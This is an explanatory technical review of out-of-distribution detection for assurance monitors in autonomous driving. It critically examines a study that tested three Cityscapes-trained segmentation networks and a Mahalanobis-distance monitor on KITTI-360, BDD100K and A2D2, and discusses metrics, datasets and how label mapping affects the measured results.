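# Repeatability of Out-of-Distribution Detection Results Across Driving Datasets

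## What is an assurance monitor, and what must hold for its results to repeat?

An assurance monitor runs beside a learned component, such as the neural network that interprets a car's camera images, and signals when the rest of the system should not rely on that component's output. Many monitors use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which measures how far the current input differs from the training data. Researchers usually test such a monitor on one or two datasets of road images, and the results often change on another dataset.

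Suppose a car uses a network that assigns every pixel of a street scene to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or person. The network was trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German city streets. The car then drives in Israel, with its camera mounted at a different angle, and a mattress lies in the lane. None of the 19 classes fits a mattress, so the network will probably assign those pixels to one of them anyway, perhaps with high confidence. The new streets and camera angle may do no harm, or they may cause wrong labels across half the image. An assurance monitor receives the same image and must either raise an alarm or stay silent. The car is unusable if the monitor raises an alarm at every foreign street, but the mattress goes unnoticed if it stays silent. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues,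 2024) describes a version of this test, without the mattress, that used images from three other driving datasets to test three networks trained on Cityscapes.

### Where the term comes from

DARPA (2017), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced its Assured Autonomy programme on 16 August 2017. The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, argued that existing safety standards were developed for systems with a human in the loop and assumed that a machine stops learning once it enters service. Physical trials alone could not solve the problem, since they could run into the millions and last for decades. The programme focused on learning-enabled cyber-physical systems, which the programme description, *Assured Autonomy*, defines as systems with at least one component whose behaviour depends on knowledge acquired through learning.

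The term "assurance monitor" appears in slides that Neema showed to prospective bidders a day before the announcement. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, treated design-stage tests and proofs as evidence that holds only under certain conditions, and wanted monitors to check those conditions during operation. Among other things, he asked for monitors that detect shifts in the data as the operating environment diverges from the training environment. The term was in use by August 2017, but it is unclear whether Neema coined it.

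The idea is older. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a system that switches to a safe alternative when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour, and cites a 2013 study of run-time assurance for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Xenofon Koutsoukos, who co-wrote that study, later worked on a series of detectors that his group at Vanderbilt University presents as assurance monitors. The group built them because a low average error during training is a poor guide to whether the component is right on the road, where conditions may differ.

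*Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components* (Hartsell, Mahadevan et al., 2019) defines assurance monitoring as continuously watching the learned component and indicating when confidence in its output is low. When the monitor raises an alarm, a separate safety controller takes over and, for example, slows the vehicle. Engineers must design and verify that controller independently.

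Other authors use different names for much the same thing. Henriksson and colleagues call it a "supervisor", which complements the network and detects anomalies. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) prefer "runtime monitor" or "safety monitor". Their monitor also has a different task, which is to catch the network's hazardous errors. Unfamiliar inputs and errors often coincide, but not always. A network may correctly process a street unlike any in its training data, or miss a pedestrian in a scene that looks ordinary. A monitor can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs well and errors badly on the same images.

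### Scores, thresholds and detectors

The monitor contains a detector that gives each input an OOD score, which should be higher for less familiar inputs. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. To evaluate a detector, researchers need a dataset pair. The first dataset is in-distribution, normally images held out from the training dataset, and they treat the second as OOD.

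In-distribution and out-of-distribution images can come from the same dataset. Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE*, trained a detector on 1,000 daytime images from the nuScenes dataset and tested it on 100 other daytime images and 100 night images from the same dataset. Their rule of thumb was to set the threshold above the 70th percentile of the training scores, though they noted that the right value depends on the case. At the lowest threshold this rule allows, nearly 30% of the training images would trigger an alarm. Others set the alarm by conformal prediction, a statistical method that Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) use to bound the error rate in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*.

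Detectors fall into four broad families, following a 2021 survey that Henriksson and colleagues adopt:

- Softmax-based detectors, which belong to the survey's classification-based family, use the class probabilities that the network already computes (softmax is the function that produces them) and give a high OOD score when the largest probability is low.
- Distance-based detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data, usually in the network's internal representation or its output and not in raw pixels.
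- Density-based detectors fit a probability distribution to the training data and give a high score to inputs that are improbable under it.
- Reconstruction-based detectors train a second network to compress and rebuild familiar images, and take the rebuilding error as the score.

The boundaries between the four families are loose. Henriksson and colleagues classify their own method as distance-based, but it fits a Gaussian distribution to each class and measures distances between softmax outputs, so it borrows from three of the four families. Sundar and colleagues use a type of network that reconstructs images, but take their score from its compressed representation, partly because this needs less computation. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022), in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, use five categories instead of four. Saying that distance-based detectors did best in an evaluation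 therefore means little without specifying the exact method.

### What counts as unfamiliar

The term OOD covers two different situations. In one, an object of a new class appears, like the mattress. In the other, the classes stay the same but the conditions change, through rain, darkness or a different camera. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, an undated set of slides by Koutsoukos, gives an example of each. On airport images, he treated persons as the unknown class and trained only on aircraft and ground vehicles. In a simulated emergency-braking system, the training images had rain levels from 0 to 20 on a scale that runs to 100, so heavier rain was the unfamiliar condition.

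*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes changed conditions as covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the probability of each label for a given input, p(y|x), does not. It also distinguishes inputs that are unfamiliar to the network from inputs outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions the vehicle was designed for. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, though the network may never learn that sign if only a few training images contain it. Both signs should trigger an alarm, but more European training data could fix only the failure to learn the European one.

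Researchers have considerable freedom in deciding what counts as OOD. In another test, Sundar and colleagues trained on images with light traffic and no pedestrians, and counted heavy traffic with pedestrians as OOD, though most driving systems meet those conditions routinely. Their result may be sound for the question they asked, but it doesn't show how the same detector would respond to a mattress or to fog. Researchers therefore need to state how the OOD inputs in each study differ from the training data.

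Studies also differ in what they score. Sundar and colleagues score whole images, which suits darkness or rain but may miss a small object in an otherwise familiar street. Bogdoll and colleagues describe methods that score each detected object, for instance by checking whether the network's estimates of its position and class vary too much. Henriksson and colleagues score each pixel. The choice affects the sample size, since 500 Cityscapes images yield 500 image scores or about a billion pixel scores, though neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Bogdoll and colleagues also arrange anomalies by level (pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario), each harder to detect than the one before. These levels describe the anomaly rather than what is scored, so a detector that scores pixels can be used to find object-level anomalies.

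### The standard metrics

Suppose a detector gives five in-distribution images the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and four OOD images the scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input, so guessing gives 0.5. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to pair an OOD image with an in-distribution image, and the OOD image scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85.

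FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the monitor flags when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. With only four OOD images, catching 95% means catching all four, so the threshold must lie just below 0.5. The monitor then also flags one of the five in-distribution images, the one at 0.8, so FPR95 is 20%. Some papers instead set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, and report the share of OOD inputs that also pass. On the same nine scores that figure is 75%, because a threshold high enough to pass all five in-distribution images also passes three of the four OOD images. FPR95 values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

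The area under the precision-recall curve combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of OOD inputs that the monitor catches. A common way to compute it is to lower the threshold step by step and average the precision at each newly caught OOD image. Here that gives (1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5)/4, or about 0.80. Unlike AUROC and FPR95, this metric depends on how common OOD inputs are. If the test set held ten copies of each familiar image, the same detector's AUROC and FPR95 would stay the same, but its area under the precision-recall curve would fall to 0.42.

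Intersection over union (IoU) scores the segmentation network, not the detector. For one class, it divides the number of pixels that both the prediction and the label assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it. If a car covers 100 pixels and the network marks 90 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80/110, or 0.73. Henriksson and colleagues define risk as one minus IoU on the pixels that the monitor accepts, and compare it with pixel coverage, the share of labelled pixels that still receive a prediction. They also report an area under the ROC curve, but compute it within each evaluation set, so it is not the AUROC of a dataset pair.

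All of these metrics evaluate only the output of the network or the monitor. Guerin and colleagues propose measuring the effect on the vehicle: how much hazard the monitor removes, how much remains, and how much the alarms reduce the vehicle's ability to do its job. Their scheme can treat a missed pedestrian in the lane differently from one on the pavement, whereas AUROC counts them the same. This requires estimating the consequences of each error, which is difficult outside simulation.

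### The datasets

Six image sources recur in this literature. The details of the first four come from Henriksson and colleagues, and those of nuScenes from Sundar and colleagues.

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Street scenes from mostly German cities; 2048 × 1024 pixels; 30 classes, of which the benchmark uses 19 |
| KITTI-360 | Streets in Karlsruhe, Germany; very wide images of 1408 × 376 pixels; 37 classes, with labelling modelled on Cityscapes |
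| BDD100K | Scenes mostly from the east and west coasts of the United States, with a small part from Israel; 1280 × 720 pixels; 19 classes |
| A2D2 | Audi's recordings from south-eastern Germany; 1920 × 1208 pixels; 38 classes, some finer than those of Cityscapes |
| nuScenes and nuImages | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds with 3D boxes for 23 object classes and notes on weather and time of day; nuImages is a companion set of camera images |
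| CARLA | An open-source driving simulator in which researchers set the rain and other conditions themselves |

### What it means for a result to repeat

*Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), distinguishes three terms. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group can obtain the same result using the original authors' artifacts, which include code, scripts and input datasets, while replicability means that the group can do so using artifacts it develops entirely on its own. Older papers may use the last two terms the other way round, because ACM swapped their definitions in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains.

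None of the three quite fits a monitor moved from Cityscapes to BDD100K. An evaluation can be perfectly reproducible, with public code and the same numbers on every machine, and still apply only to Cityscapes. Repeating it on the same dataset with a new random seed or a different team doesn't rule this out. A result is repeatable across datasets if it holds, within a stated tolerance, on datasets other than the one where researchers measured it. Guerin and colleagues warn against assuming that it will. They argue that a measurement applies only to one network in one operating domain, and that nothing guarantees similar performance elsewhere. This is an argument about method, not an experimental finding, and some results may still carry over better than others.

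Three kinds of result should be considered separately. The score level is the value of a metric, such as an AUROC of 0.85, which an engineer needs to claim that a monitor is good enough. The ranking of detectors matters to someone who has to choose one. The alarm rate at a fixed threshold determines how often the car slows down unnecessarily and how many OOD inputs the monitor catches. The nine invented scores show how one of these results can repeat while another changes. In the second row of the table below, a new camera raises every score by 0.2. In the third, the familiar images are unchanged, but the OOD images are milder and score 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.9.

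| Test | AUROC | FPR95 | False alarms at a threshold of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.85 | 20% | 20% |
| New camera, all scores 0.2 higher | 0.85 | 20% | 60% |
| Milder OOD images | 0.55 | 80% | 20% |

With the new camera, the AUROC repeats exactly because it depends only on the order of the scores, even though false alarms triple. FPR95 hides the shift as well, because its definition sets a new threshold for each pair, whereas a car on the road keeps the threshold its engineers chose. For the false-alarm rate to repeat, the scores of familiar images must stay in roughly the same place, regardless of how the OOD images score. For the AUROC to repeat, the scores of the two groups must overlap to about the same degree. The milder images change that overlap without affecting the false-alarm rate.

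Repeating a ranking is a weaker requirement than repeating a score level, since all the detectors can score lower on a new dataset as long as their order stays the same. But the ranking can change too. If a rival detector had an AUROC of 0.80 on the original pair and 0.60 on the milder one, it would move from second place to first even though its own performance got worse.

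## What happens when one monitor is tested on four driving datasets?

A simple way to test repeatability is to change only the images and keep the network and monitor the same. Henriksson and colleagues presented such a test at an IEEE conference on AI testing in 2023. They took three networks that others had trained on Cityscapes, fitted the same kind of monitor to each, and ran them on images from Cityscapes, KITTI-360, BDD100K and A2D2. At the error level the study allowed, the monitor kept over 98% of the pixels in new Cityscapes images but less than 1% in BDD100K images.

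### The networks and the images

The three networks are PSPNet (pyramid scene parsing network) and two versions of DeepLabv3+. PSPNet and one version of DeepLabv3+ extract image features with a large backbone, ResNet101, while the other version uses the much lighter MobileNet-v2. All three perform similarly on the Cityscapes validation images, with an average IoU between 80% and 82.5%.

Henriksson and colleagues looked for datasets with labels and image sizes comparable to those of Cityscapes. They also needed each image's location, to be sure that the test images showed other cities. KITTI-360 and A2D2 include GPS coordinates. BDD100K includes them only for its object-detection images, so the researchers matched these to the segmentation images by identifier and kept the segmentation images they could locate. They divided these into an American and an Israeli set. KITTI-360 also provides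 two sets, its original training and validation images, although none of the three networks had trained on either. A2D2 and the Cityscapes validation images bring the total to six evaluation sets, and the Cityscapes training images serve as a reference. The researchers scored all of them on the 19 classes of the Cityscapes benchmark, renaming classes without changing their definitions.

### The Mahalanobis distance

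The detector compares the network's output for a pixel with the outputs that the network normally gives when it is right. For each pixel, the network produces 19 softmax probabilities, one per class. The normal outputs come from running the Cityscapes training images through each network and collecting up to a million correctly classified pixels per class, with at most 10,000 from any one image. The pixels collected for each class c give a mean output μ_c, which is a vector of 19 numbers, and a covariance matrix S_c, which is a 19 × 19 table of how much each probability varies and how the probabilities vary together. These define a Gaussian distribution for that class.

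When the network assigns a new pixel with output o to class c, the OOD score of that pixel is its Mahalanobis distance from the Gaussian of class c:

d_c(o) = √[(o − μ_c) S_c⁻¹ (o − μ_c)ᵀ]

*Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) describes the Mahalanobis distance as the number of standard deviations from the mean, generalised to many dimensions. For a single output with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value of 0.75 has a distance of 3. With several outputs, the distance also depends on the correlations between them. If two outputs each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The point (1, −1) has the larger distance because the two outputs nearly always rise and fall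 together, and here one is high while the other is low.

Lee and colleagues used the distance in 2018 to score whole images. Henriksson and colleagues present its use on single pixels as part of their own contribution, but *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* had already applied it to pixels in 2019. The 2019 paper took its vectors from the layer before the output, whereas the 2023 study used the softmax output itself. The 2023 detector therefore cannot distinguish two pixels with the same 19 probabilities, whatever they show. If the network labels a mattress as road and gives it the probabilities that real road usually gets, the distance is small and the monitor accepts the pixel.

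The formula also needs the inverse of every S_c, but these matrices have no inverse. The 19 softmax probabilities sum to one, so any one of them can be calculated from the other 18, which makes every S_c singular. The paper reports using the inverse but mentions neither the problem nor a remedy. Leaving out one class or using a pseudo-inverse would solve it, and both give the same distances as long as the other 18 probabilities vary independently enough. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of each matrix would also work, but the distances would then depend on the constant. If the software inverted the matrices unchanged, rounding errors may have made this possible and then distorted the distances. The choice of method could change the order of the pixels and therefore every result except the IoU of the unmonitored network, so anyone who repeats the study needs to know which method was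 used.

### Risk, pixel coverage and the 15% limit

A lower distance threshold makes the monitor reject more pixels, which reduces pixel coverage and should reduce risk (one minus IoU on the accepted pixels). Plotting risk against coverage for many thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve. Researchers use the same curve for other models that may decline to answer. For example, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) summarises it by the area under the curve and by the largest coverage possible at a chosen risk.

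Henriksson's doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), presents the risk-coverage curve for PSPNet on the Cityscapes training images. Without a monitor, the risk is about 12%. Rejecting roughly a quarter of the pixels halves the risk to 6%, and reducing it to 5% lowers coverage to 62%. No threshold brings the risk down to 2%. If a safety engineer required a 2% risk, the developers would have to improve the network, limit the conditions in which the car may drive, or negotiate a weaker requirement.

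For the four-dataset study, Henriksson and colleagues assumed that the network's risk must not exceed 15% and its coverage must be at least 50%. These illustrative requirements apply only to the network, and the whole perception system would have to meet stricter ones. They also note that rejecting a prediction only indicates that it is uncertain and that the vehicle should proceed with caution, and doesn't remove the danger.

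The paper counts an evaluation set as in-distribution if some threshold meets both requirements. Whether a set is OOD therefore depends on the network and the chosen limits as well as on the images. For example, the KITTI-360 validation images were in-distribution for PSPNet but OOD for DeepLab with MobileNet. This differs from the usual practice of deciding in advance which dataset is OOD. The paper also follows that practice when it treats everything outside Cityscapes as outliers.

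### The results

The table gives the IoU, the AUC (area under the ROC curve) and the pixel coverage at 15% risk. Each cell gives values for PSPNet, DeepLab-MobileNet and DeepLab-ResNet, in that order. The paper doesn't define the AUC in detail, but it appears to measure how well the distance separates misclassified pixels from correctly classified ones within one evaluation set. A value of 0.5 would again be no better than guessing.

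| Evaluation set | IoU (%) | AUC | Coverage at 15% risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes training | 86.21 / 84.81 / 85.53 | 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.91 | 99.48 / 99.50 / 99.66 |
| Cityscapes validation (500 images) | 82.48 / 80.05 / 80.95 | 0.89 / 0.88 / 0.88 | 99.19 / 98.18 / 98.67 |
| KITTI-360 training (49,004) | 74.41 / 71.66 / 76.10 | 0.77 / 0.73 / 0.80 | 94.59 / 62.22 / 98.31 |
| KITTI-360 validation (12,276) | 72.81 / 70.92 / 74.73 | 0.76 / 0.72 / 0.79 | 86.19 / 46.36 / 93.48 |
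| A2D2 (41,277) | 59.38 / 52.82 / 68.77 | 0.64 / 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.01 / 42.66 |
| BDD100K USA (3,281) | 46.86 / 47.57 / 57.45 | 0.63 / 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.08 / 0.06 / 0.61 |
| BDD100K Israel (362) | 45.07 / 42.01 / 57.31 | 0.61 / 0.54 / 0.69 | 0.16 / 0.01 / 0.07 |

PSPNet has the highest IoU on the Cityscapes validation images, by 1.5 points, but DeepLab-ResNet has the highest IoU and the highest AUC on every other dataset. An engineer who chose a network by its Cityscapes IoU would therefore miss the one that does best elsewhere. DeepLab-ResNet's lead in IoU is under two points on KITTI-360, more than nine on A2D2 and more than twelve on the Israeli images. Both networks use ResNet101 as their backbone, so the backbone can't explain the difference. The results come from only one trained copy of each network, so the reason could lie in the architecture, in the training procedure or partly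 in chance.

The highest coverage on BDD100K is 0.61%, for DeepLab-ResNet on the American images. If every pixel in a BDD100K image has a label, that is about 5,600 of 920,000 pixels, enough to fill a square 75 pixels wide. To keep half of the pixels, this network would need a risk limit of 28.59%, nearly twice the assumed limit. On the Israeli images, PSPNet keeps slightly more pixels than DeepLab-ResNet, 0.16% against 0.07%, but both coverages are too low to be useful in a car.

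The result for A2D2 is less clear. DeepLab-ResNet keeps 42.66% of the pixels at 15% risk and reaches 50% coverage at 15.24% risk, so it misses the requirement by 0.24 percentage points. With a limit of 15.5%, A2D2 would have counted as in-distribution for this network. The other two networks keep almost no pixels. A2D2's finer labels may have unfairly lowered all three networks' scores.

The AUC matters more than the IoU for judging the monitor, because the network is expected to make more mistakes on unfamiliar streets and the monitor is there to catch them. The AUC also fell, from 0.88 or 0.89 on the Cityscapes validation images to between 0.54 and 0.80 on the other datasets. For PSPNet and DeepLab-MobileNet, the AUC was never higher on a dataset with a lower IoU. DeepLab-ResNet was an exception, with a higher AUC on the American images than on A2D2 despite a much lower IoU. The monitor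 generally became worse at finding errors as they became more frequent.

This also means that the networks are not the only cause of the low coverage. A perfect monitor would reject every wrong pixel and keep every correct one. Even on BDD100K, DeepLab-ResNet probably classified well over half of the pixels correctly, because IoU counts each mistake against two classes and gives rare classes as much weight as road or sky. With perfect detector scores, the network would probably have passed.

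The table's IoU and coverage figures seem to conflict. PSPNet's IoU of 82.48% on the Cityscapes validation images corresponds to a risk of 17.52%, yet PSPNet keeps 99.19% of the pixels at the 15% risk limit. The gap is larger for DeepLab-ResNet on the KITTI-360 training images, with an initial risk of 23.9% and a coverage of 98.31%. Both figures could be right, because rejecting a few wrong pixels from rare classes can noticeably raise an average over 19 classes. Alternatively, IoU may have been computed over each dataset as a whole, and the curve averaged over single images. The thesis gives some support to this, because its curve for PSPNet on the training images starts at a risk of about 12%, while the table implies 13.8%. In either case, the IoU column should not be read as the starting point of the curve.

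### When stricter rejection increases risk

The authors expected risk to fall steadily as the monitor became stricter, but on several evaluation sets it rose for networks including PSPNet. *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024), a paper on how segmentation networks can reject their own predictions, notes that rejecting more predictions usually lowers risk but need not. The car from the previous section shows how this can happen. The network marked 80 pixels of it correctly and made 30 errors, so the IoU was 80/110 and the risk 27%. If the monitor rejects 30 of the correct pixels and only 5 of the errors, the IoU falls to 50/75 and the risk rises to 33%.

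In that case, an engineer who lowers the threshold to be safe would make the remaining output less reliable. Henriksson and colleagues attribute the effect to overfitting, which makes the network overconfident, so that the monitor removes correct pixels rather than wrong ones. They suggest also requiring that risk not rise as rejection becomes stricter. Overfitting is a plausible cause, but the study doesn't test it, since it used finished networks and had no versions with less overfitting for comparison. Averaging over classes may also contribute, because once the monitor has rejected nearly all pixels of a rare class, a few remaining errors can sharply lower that class's IoU and pull the average down.

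### The claim about unseen datasets

In the abstract, the authors conclude that rejection can drastically reduce risk while lowering coverage, "even when applied on unseen datasets". They tested three networks on five evaluation sets from outside Cityscapes. The networks met the assumed requirements in five of the fifteen tests, all on KITTI-360, which resembles Cityscapes in both location and labelling. In the results section, the authors write that all models "fall short" on BDD100K and A2D2.

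The claim is easier to defend if risk can fall "drastically" without falling enough to pass. For DeepLab-ResNet on A2D2, the IoU implies an initial risk of 31.2%, and rejecting half of the pixels lowers it to 15.24%. On BDD100K, rejecting half lowers it from about 43% to 28.59%. These comparisons assume that the IoU column and the curve are on the same scale, which is uncertain. For the other two networks on these datasets, the risk reaches 15% only when almost no pixels are left. The reduction therefore carried over to new datasets for one network, but the coverage lost to achieve it differed greatly between datasets.

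### Weaknesses in the design

The study gave each image its own set of 60 thresholds, spread between the smallest and largest distances in that image, whereas a car would use a fixed threshold. It then averaged risk and coverage over all images at each of the 60 positions. The midpoint of the range is a threshold of 5 for an image whose distances run from 0 to 10, but 50 for an image whose distances run from 0 to 100. The paper acknowledges that this procedure is infeasible online and regards the results as the best the monitor can achieve.

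Another drawback is that the thresholds adapt to each image, so the monitor can't use the fact that a whole image lies unusually far from the training data. It could keep as many pixels in an image of thick fog as in one of a sunny street if the distances were spread in the same way. One extreme pixel can also stretch the range so far that, with even spacing, most of the 60 threshold positions accept nearly the whole image and only a few separate the remaining pixels. It is therefore unclear whether a fixed threshold would do worse or, on some datasets, better. The study never used a fixed threshold, so it can't show how often one would raise false alarms on a new dataset.

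All three networks were trained on the same Cityscapes images. Their agreement shows that the decline is not specific to one architecture, but networks trained on other data might not decline on the same datasets. Training on BDD100K and testing on Cityscapes would show whether BDD100K is difficult in itself or only for networks trained on German streets. The authors call their comparison unfair for this reason and recommend retraining on images from several datasets. *Fool Me Once* (2021) had already trained on Cityscapes and BDD100K together and held out WildDash, a collection of unusual driving scenes, for testing.

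The datasets also differ in several ways at once, including country, camera, image quality, scene composition and labels. The paper attributes the decline mainly to labels and camera position. In the thesis, Henriksson goes further and concludes that inconsistent labels did the most harm and that the place where the images were taken matters less. The study design cannot support this ranking because it does not separate the differences, and the results do not clearly fit the ranking either. The networks did worst on BDD100K, even though its 19 classes completely match those of the Cityscapes benchmark.

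Finally, the study includes no other detector. The simplest alternative would be a softmax-based detector, which needs no Gaussians or matrix inversion. Without that comparison, the results don't show whether the Mahalanobis distance is better than the probabilities it is computed from. Henriksson writes that the experiments in his thesis are too few for general conclusions, and that methods that worked on small images often needed considerable tuning on realistic ones.

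### Repeats and related tests

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study. *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites it but addresses a different task. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) has the closest later design. It also takes its training labels from Cityscapes and includes KITTI and BDD100K among its test datasets. Its main tests use images from London, the New Forest and the Scottish Highlands, in order of decreasing similarity to Cityscapes, to show the effect of a growing shift. But its networks also train on unlabelled images from the new places. The three networks of 2023 had no such preparation, so the results can neither confirm nor refute the earlier ones.

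Two other groups tested Cityscapes-trained networks on different datasets and with different scores, which helps to show which findings are general. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, March 2023), which appeared a few months before the four-dataset study, compared older ResNet-based networks with newer ones, most of them transformers, on street scenes from India and European images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. It measured how close the order of rejection came to a perfect order, corrected for the network's accuracy, rather than coverage at a fixed risk, which favours the more accurate network. The older networks were better at ranking their own errors on Cityscapes, but the newer ones overtook them as the shift grew. Like the change from PSPNet to DeepLab-ResNet, this shows that the best choice on Cityscapes need not be the best choice elsewhere.

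de Jorge and colleagues also offer a possible reason for the fall in AUC. They measured calibration error, the gap between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right. Between Cityscapes and the bad-weather images, the segmentation error roughly doubled for the newer networks and tripled for the older ones, while the calibration error grew about fortyfold for all of them. Softmax outputs thus seem to become misleading much faster than the labels become wrong. That would hurt any detector that works from those outputs, including the Mahalanobis distance of the 2023 study.

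Results from later networks suggest that the decline is not inevitable. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition with one track that allowed training only on Cityscapes. The test images included bad weather and Cityscapes scenes with artificial raindrops, lens flare, inserted objects or altered backgrounds. The winning team, from Eindhoven University of Technology, started from DINOv2, a network pre-trained on a very large collection of images. One version of the team's network reached an average IoU of 75.9% and an AUROC of 0.92 for separating correct from wrong pixels by confidence. The SegFormer-B5 baseline had an IoU of 67.4% and an AUROC of 0.77. The Mask2Former baseline had nearly the same IoU as SegFormer-B5 but an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Most of these test images are altered Cityscapes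 scenes, so the winning network may not reach an AUROC of 0.92 on BDD100K.

The competition also covered unknown objects, which the four-dataset study left out. The Eindhoven team's best version for finding such objects (AUROC 0.99) was the worst of its DINOv2 versions at ranking its own errors on ordinary pixels (0.88). A monitor that does well in a test like that of Henriksson and colleagues may still miss an unknown object such as the mattress, and the reverse is also possible.

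The suggestion to train on several datasets has been partly tested. In a second track of their competition, Vu and colleagues allowed entrants to add BDD100K and five other datasets to Cityscapes. The best entry in that track scored 62.6 on the competition's combined index, against 77.9 for the best entry with Cityscapes alone. The two winners used different pre-trained networks, so the gap can't be attributed to the extra data. PixOOD, a detector that one team entered in both tracks, scored 60.8 in the track that allowed extra data and 61.2 in the Cityscapes-only track, though the two entries may have differed in other ways.

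## How do class lists and labelling rules change the measured performance?

In his thesis, Henriksson blamed inconsistent labels for most of the decline on new datasets. A new dataset usually has a different class list, and often different rules for applying it. Evaluators judge every prediction against that list, so the score can fall even if the network and the monitor work as well as before.

Class coverage can mean the set of classes the annotators labelled, which determines which predictions count as correct. It can also mean the number of examples of each class in the dataset, which determines how reliable an average over classes is, or a distribution fitted to a single class.

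### Four label lists and one class mapping

The class counts below come from Henriksson and colleagues, who compared all four datasets on the 19 classes of the Cityscapes benchmark.

| Dataset | Classes | What a comparison on the 19 classes requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 30 | Leaving out 11 less prominent classes |
| KITTI-360 | 37 | Leaving out the extra classes; the labelling follows Cityscapes |
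| A2D2 | 38 | Merging finer classes and deciding what to do with those that have no counterpart |
| BDD100K | 19 | Nothing, as far as the list goes |

Henriksson and colleagues found all 19 classes in all four datasets. However, Oberdiek, Rottmann and Fink (2020), in *Detection and Retrieval of Out-of-Distribution Objects in Semantic Segmentation*, called A2D2's labels incompatible with those of Cityscapes. The table below is a class mapping, which translates one dataset's labels into another's. It combines examples from both papers and shows where the labels conflict.

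| A2D2 label | Cityscapes class | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Normal street | Road | None |
| Drivable cobblestone | Road | A correct prediction of "road" is an error unless the evaluator merges the two street labels |
| Bicycle, including the person riding it | Bicycle and rider | A correct prediction of "rider" is an error |
| Road blocks | Fence, wall or guard rail | One label covers several classes, plus motorway fences that city streets lack |
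| Utility vehicle | Train for trams, none for excavators | One label mixes known and unknown objects |
| Tractor | None | The object is unknown to the network |

Suppose an A2D2 image shows 1,000 pixels of road surface, 800 labelled "normal street" and 200 labelled "drivable cobblestone". The network classifies all 1,000 pixels as road. If the evaluator merges the two labels, the IoU for road is 100%. If the evaluator only renames "normal street" to "road", the IoU is 80%.

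The mapping also affects the monitor's score. The network's output for the cobblestones resembles its output for other roads, so the monitor accepts them and the evaluator records 200 missed errors. Suppose the image also contains 100 real errors, which the monitor separates from correct pixels with an AUC of 0.90. The cobblestones have an AUC of 0.50 because they score like correct pixels. The measured AUC is then (100 × 0.90 + 200 × 0.50)/300, or about 0.63. These pixel counts are invented, so the result's similarity to the real A2D2 values, which lay between 0.61 and 0.69, is not evidence that labels caused those values.

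Henriksson and colleagues suggest merging the street labels but did not rerun the test with merged labels. Merging A2D2 labels would not resolve the riders and road blocks, because A2D2's labels for these are coarser than those in Cityscapes. The evaluator would have to merge Cityscapes classes as well.

### A2D2 as a source of unknown objects

Oberdiek and colleagues merged the Cityscapes and A2D2 class lists into the same seven categories (flat, construction, object, nature, sky, human and vehicle) and left out unlabelled pixels. They also moved riders from "human" to "vehicle", so that a cyclist falls into the same category under either labelling rule. They then ran a DeepLabv3+ network trained on Cityscapes on about 2,100 A2D2 images, which included 2,000 random ones and every image with a tractor.

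With this mapping, the network reached an average IoU of 77.4% on A2D2, compared with 92.2% on the category labels of the Cityscapes test set. A gap of about 15 points remained after the mapping had removed most of the label conflicts. The three networks in the four-dataset study lost between 12 and 27 points from Cityscapes to A2D2 on the 19 classes. Because the two studies used different networks and images, the difference between their losses does not isolate the effect of the labels. Still, the remaining gap makes it unlikely that labels caused the whole decline on A2D2.

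For their main experiment, Oberdiek and colleagues wanted to find objects that Cityscapes lacks, so they dropped the mapping and used A2D2's full class list. Their detector, MetaSeg, scores whole segments, regions that the network assigns to one class. It summarises each segment's softmax uncertainty and shape in 75 measures, from which a small second network, trained only on familiar data, estimates the segment's IoU. The researchers took an estimate below 0.5 as a sign of an unknown object and ignored anything smaller than 128 × 128 pixels.

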